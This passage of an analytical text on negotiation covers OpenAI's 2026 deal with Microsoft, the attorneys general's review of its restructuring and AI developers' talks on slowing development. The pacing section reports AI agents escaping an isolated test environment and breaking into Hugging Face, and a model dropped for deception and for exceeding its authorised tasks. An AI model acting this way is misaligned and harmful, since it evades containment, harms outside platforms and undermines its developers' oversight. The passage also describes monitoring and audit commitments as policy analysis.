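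OpenAI's position had improved in two other ways. It no longer needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, so the investors' deadline no longer gave Microsoft leverage. In late March, it also completed a $122bn funding round, with Amazon among the investors, at a valuation of $852bn. The April terms are good evidence that alternatives matter, because OpenAI made much the same demand twice and succeeded only after its alternatives had improved. But since several things had changed at once, the terms don't show how much of the success was due to Amazon.

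In return for Microsoft giving up exclusivity, OpenAI's payments to it no longer depended on whether OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share (20%, according to The Decoder) of its own revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

The companies didn't publish the cap on OpenAI's payments. Palyekar (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, relayed a figure of $38bn from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97bn by 2030, compared with paying the same percentage without a limit. That may be too high, because OpenAI could save at most $54bn if the earlier limit of $92bn applied to total payments and was still in force.

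Both figures overstate what Microsoft gave up, because under the October terms the payments would have stopped if the expert panel had verified AGI. Microsoft exchanged a larger but uncertain income for a smaller, safer one. This exchange would be more attractive to a company that thought AGI was close or that disliked risk.

Microsoft's alternatives were improving too. The October deal had allowed it to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and in June *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported on Microsoft's own advanced models. The report came after the April revision, but Microsoft would have known during the talks how its models were progressing. If it expected to need OpenAI less, exclusive rights to OpenAI's models were worth less to it and easier to give up.

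Microsoft and OpenAI have kept working together despite these better alternatives. Ámbito reports that Microsoft's revenue from its dealings with OpenAI reached $10bn in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its total revenue. That revenue was $24.1bn in the whole financial year that ended in June. The alternatives changed the terms of a relationship that both companies still found profitable, whereas in the Anthropic dispute better alternatives probably made a deal less likely.

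### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Her office hired outside lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside OpenAI saw the decision as a setback for Altman and the investors, but a necessary one to calm the opposition.

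The attorneys general had a strong position because delay did them little harm. Until OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit would keep control and its claim to any profits above the cap, which the attorneys general wanted to protect. They also didn't need to win a lawsuit, because one still pending at the end of 2025 could have allowed investors to withdraw money.

The May concession may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. If the nonprofit had given up control, it would have had a claim to compensation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had estimated that control was worth at least $30bn, according to The Markup (2025). By leaving control with the nonprofit, OpenAI weakened the case for such a payment. Ten days later, its lawyers wrote to California that there was no need to value a change of control that would not occur.

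Weissman also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but it reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but not enough leverage over the staff to make the decision last.

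The final commitments went further than the May announcement. In their May letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that directors of the new company would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company's conduct. Under the October agreements, directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Because both versions are public, this change is better evidence of the attorneys general's influence than the May concession, which OpenAI may have had other reasons to make.

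Other commitments mostly preserved existing arrangements. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes clear that the committee already had this power. The states gained assurance that the power would survive the restructuring. The committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings. Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least one more director who is not on the company's board.

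California also secured annual public reports and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. The memorandum is a commitment in the strict sense, because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. The memorandum's effect on safety will depend on the committee's willingness to stop a profitable product, which no contract can guarantee.

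### Leaving California, and leaving Europe

In September 2025, while the reviews were under way, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. The Journal put the funding at stake at $19bn. OpenAI responded that it was proud to be a California-based company and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

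OpenAI therefore never openly threatened to leave. If the report was accurate, the executives may only have been working out their alternatives, as negotiation handbooks advise. But Bonta would have learned of the idea from the newspapers, whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted him to.

He had good reason to doubt it. California's law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, so OpenAI couldn't have escaped his supervision just by moving its headquarters. It would still have needed Delaware's approval. OpenAI has nearly 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco, according to Hoodline. Moving would also have risked losing employees to nearby rivals that were eager to hire them. OpenAI could hardly have completed a move in the four months before the investors' deadline, and starting one would have made the restructuring harder.

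A threat to expand elsewhere would have been more believable. OpenAI could have kept its offices in San Francisco and hired its next thousand employees in Texas, which would have hurt it much less. It could also have carried out the threat in small steps, like Schelling's government that cuts aid a little at a time. California had something to lose, since OpenAI, according to the memorandum, brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1bn a year in economic benefits.

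In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and said it would expand there. The promise is fairly weak because it is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's freedom to advance the mission. The nonprofit also has to give the attorney general only 21 days' notice before consenting to a move. The inclusion of the promise suggests that the location mattered to California, but there is no public evidence that Bonta accepted weaker safeguards in exchange.

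Altman had spoken more openly about leaving in May 2023, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. European politicians criticised the remark, and two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

His first statement worked as a threat only if listeners thought he meant that OpenAI would leave rather than accept rules it disliked. Taken literally, it described what any company that cannot obey the law has to do. Leaving the EU would have been expensive, because OpenAI would have lost its customers there to competitors. If it had left California, it would have lost offices and staff but could have kept selling ChatGPT to Californians. In both cases, OpenAI took only days to publicly rule out leaving, and did so before either government had made its decision.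 The quick retreat in 2023 also gave Bonta a reason not to take the 2025 reports too seriously.

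## Case: AI developers' attempts to agree on a slower pace, 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and its main rivals discussed whether to slow down, which each would find easier if the others did the same. By early December, leading developers had promised to admit outside evaluators, hire auditors and set up safety controls, but they had announced no agreement limiting how fast any of them may develop AI.

### What each developer expects if nobody agrees

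In July, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable AI models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the tools for slowing together don't exist yet. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop alone.

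*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic concluded that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others had stopped. In November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

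Each developer's alternative to an agreement is therefore to keep going while its rivals do the same, and it expects to lose its position if it pauses alone. In the two-developer game described earlier, racing was the better choice even against a rival that had slowed, so promises needed enforcement. But developers who fear the technology enough may have different payoffs. Suppose racing while the rival slows is worth 2.5 to a developer instead of 4, because it would still bear the risk of a disaster. It would then prefer to slow, which is worth 3, if it knew that its rival had slowed. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability q, slowing brings 3q on average and racing brings 2.5q + (1 − q), so it slows only if q is above two thirds. This developer needs good evidence about its rivals, but it doesn't need the threat of a penalty.

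OpenAI's complaint fits this second game. Anthropic's report fits the first, since it described the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous". Public statements can't settle which account is right, because even a developer that planned to race would want its rivals to believe it was ready to slow down.

### What companies promised on their own

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests but thought it too early for stronger measures. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow down. One reason was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According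 to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part.

Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

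OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the full plan.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the evaluator pledge credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and freedom of management. The other two steps are demands that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But the pledge doesn't slow Anthropic down by itself. If no rival had followed, the company would have lost some confidentiality but kept its competitive position. The pledge is a relatively safe first move, and it could supply the verification that a later agreement would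 need.

On 30 November, Amodei announced two measures that do slow Anthropic's work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its competitors had to do the same than it will adopt alone.

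Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. Over six generations of models, waits of that length would add up to 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals may overstate the slowdown, because researchers could spend each wait preparing experiments to run as soon as it ends.

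In November, OpenAI instead gave up information by publishing figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

### Promises that depend on rivals

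Some safety policies have taken rivals' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause at the time. These clauses protected each company from being the only one to hold back.

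OpenAI's commitments were weaker than the conditional promises in the two-developer game, because its rivals had promised nothing in return and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's safeguards were good enough. If every developer had a clause letting it relax its standards when a rival's safeguards fell short, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to do so.

Companies can also rewrite these policies. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before its models reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released a model under third-level protections in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that the current one defined when the fourth level would apply. But the original promise had also included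 tests to give early warning of that level. A rival that had slowed down because of the 2023 promise would have had no remedy.

Pachocki proposed a more ambitious arrangement on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. Altman supported the idea and repeated it in an essay with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

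A developer could also stay below a limit on perplexity while improving its model in later stages of training, because perplexity reflects the first stage. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's figures, although almost three years of progress separate them. Scores also depend on the test data, and outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores because it tested the models on its own internal code. Pachocki recognises these problems and recommends combining several measures.

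### The standards authority and the White House accord

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the body would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a plan to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

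The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without it and haven't said what enforcement powers the authority would have. The lack of federal oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA, because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. A developer could leave the new authority if its rules became too burdensome.

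On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign.

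Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will assess them.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

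The accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. They also agreed to meet regularly to discuss common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, for now, each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. None of the four layers limits the pace of development.

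The administration and the six companies set deadlines on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

### Would anyone notice a broken promise?

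A company's promise is more credible if others can see whether the company keeps it, if breaking it would hurt the company, and if someone independent can check. The table applies these tests to the main commitments.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | Cost of breaking it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whether evaluators are at work and what they publish | Reputation | The evaluators, while they have access |
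| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Very little, since the research is internal | Reputation | Possibly the evaluators |
| Clauses in the 2025 safety policies | Changes to the published text | Reputation | Mostly the company itself |
| Standards authority | Nothing yet | Not set out | Auditors that it certifies |
| White House accord | Whether companies meet the deadlines | Reputation and relations with the government | Auditors that each company hires |

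Most of these promises depend on reputation, which may matter more among AI developers than in an ordinary market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The employees who signed the July statement could also embarrass an employer that broke its word, as union members do in Schelling's example, but only if they knew about the breach.

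The evaluators are supposed to provide that knowledge, and Amodei compares them to the officials regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those officials have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says outside audits are "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

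Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with such a contract has a lot to lose by publishing bad news. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

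Good evaluators would still not be enough to deter developers from breaking their promises. In the two-developer game, detection deterred cheating because the honest developer responded by racing again. Today's promises don't include a slowdown that rivals could withdraw, so a developer caught breaking a promise would face criticism but not that penalty.

### Restraint without an agreement

In September, OpenAI nevertheless dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. Reuters, citing the same report, mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at a "real competitive cost". Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security,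 according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI's decisions are evidence that a developer will accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, so a lone pause may not always be a mistake. But OpenAI may have shelved the model for reasons other than concern about wider risks. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a poor product. Another incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI may also have known that a better model was coming, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

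In addition, when a company shelves a release, customers don't get the model, but the company's own researchers may still use it to build the next one. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a well-behaved, marketable model because of its capabilities. Anthropic came closer to this in April when, as Goldstein recounts, it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. It didn't give up all the benefits, since selected partners later got access.

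### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down might be illegal in the United States. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, it would automatically rule the agreement illegal, and a safety motive would be unlikely to help. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

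Antitrust law could thus block the contract that would solve the two-developer game. Amodei suggested that governments could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI can admit evaluators or delay its own models without one, but those steps don't bind its rivals.

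Legislation could bind AI developers without an agreement between them. Amodei considers it the most effective route because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Since laws take time, he wants developers to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

### China, and the case for slowing alone

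An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also hopes that a slowdown could give safety researchers "an extra year or two". *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, estimates that Chinese models are only months behind. If that estimate is right, Amodei's hope is hard to reconcile with the limit he accepts.

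The essay suggests that the United States might not need a treaty, because Chinese developers seem to make some of their progress by training on the output of American models. If so, slower American releases would also slow China.

Suppose American developers lead by nine months and then halve their speed, so that each year they make the progress that used to take six months. If Chinese developers keep their old speed, they catch up after 18 months, by which time the slowdown has delayed American progress by nine months, the same as the original lead. Now suppose two thirds of Chinese progress depends on American models and also slows by half. Chinese developers then advance by eight months a year and take four and a half years to catch up, and the delay grows to 27 months.

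Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share, and the essay is openly speculative about it. Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. If American companies slowed their releases but not their internal research, China might fall further behind, but safety researchers would gain less time.

Amodei would protect the lead with limits on advanced chip exports, stronger security against model theft and measures against copying. Anthropic has also argued, in a document on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must stay ahead. These policies would give American developers more room to slow down, but they make an agreement with China harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

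Smaller agreements may be possible. Amodei thinks that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, followed by shared testing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and finally a general slowdown. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The White House has since announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side judge what the other is doing.

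### The President and the investors

Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and rejected a slowdown. Two weeks later he signed the accord, but at the ceremony he described AI as a contest with one winner and probably no second place. A government that believes this will see an enormous gain in racing while others hold back, so an agreement would need much stricter verification to hold. Anthropic is also an awkward advocate in Washington because of its dispute with the Defense Department.

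David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The companies' later delays partly met this challenge. But a developer could sincerely want a slower pace and still fail his test, because it would slow down only if its rivals did.

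Investors are another source of pressure. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, and Karpf sees this as a sign that Amodei isn't concerned enough to put safety before money. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's new commitments. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait. Investors may have approved of the caution or thought it would cost little, and one morning's trading isn't enough to show which.

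### Who would gain from a slower race

Many critics see the proposals as a way to protect the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. Some of these critics have their own interests at stake. Cohere, for example, competes with Anthropic.

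Amodei replies that leading the race helps Anthropic raise standards elsewhere, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic leads others to race by racing for first place itself.

A slowdown can serve developers' interests and still be a good idea, since the theory of conditional promises assumes that every party expects to gain. It matters whether the gains come from lower risk or from weaker competition, and that depends partly on the form of the limit. A cap on capability, such as the one Pachocki proposes, would let trailing developers catch up while the leaders waited, whereas a rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion would keep the leaders ahead for longer. The cost of evaluators and audits would be hardest for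 small companies to bear, unless the rules applied only to the most capable models. Gomez objects mainly to who makes the rules, so neither kind of limit would satisfy him if the leading companies wrote it.
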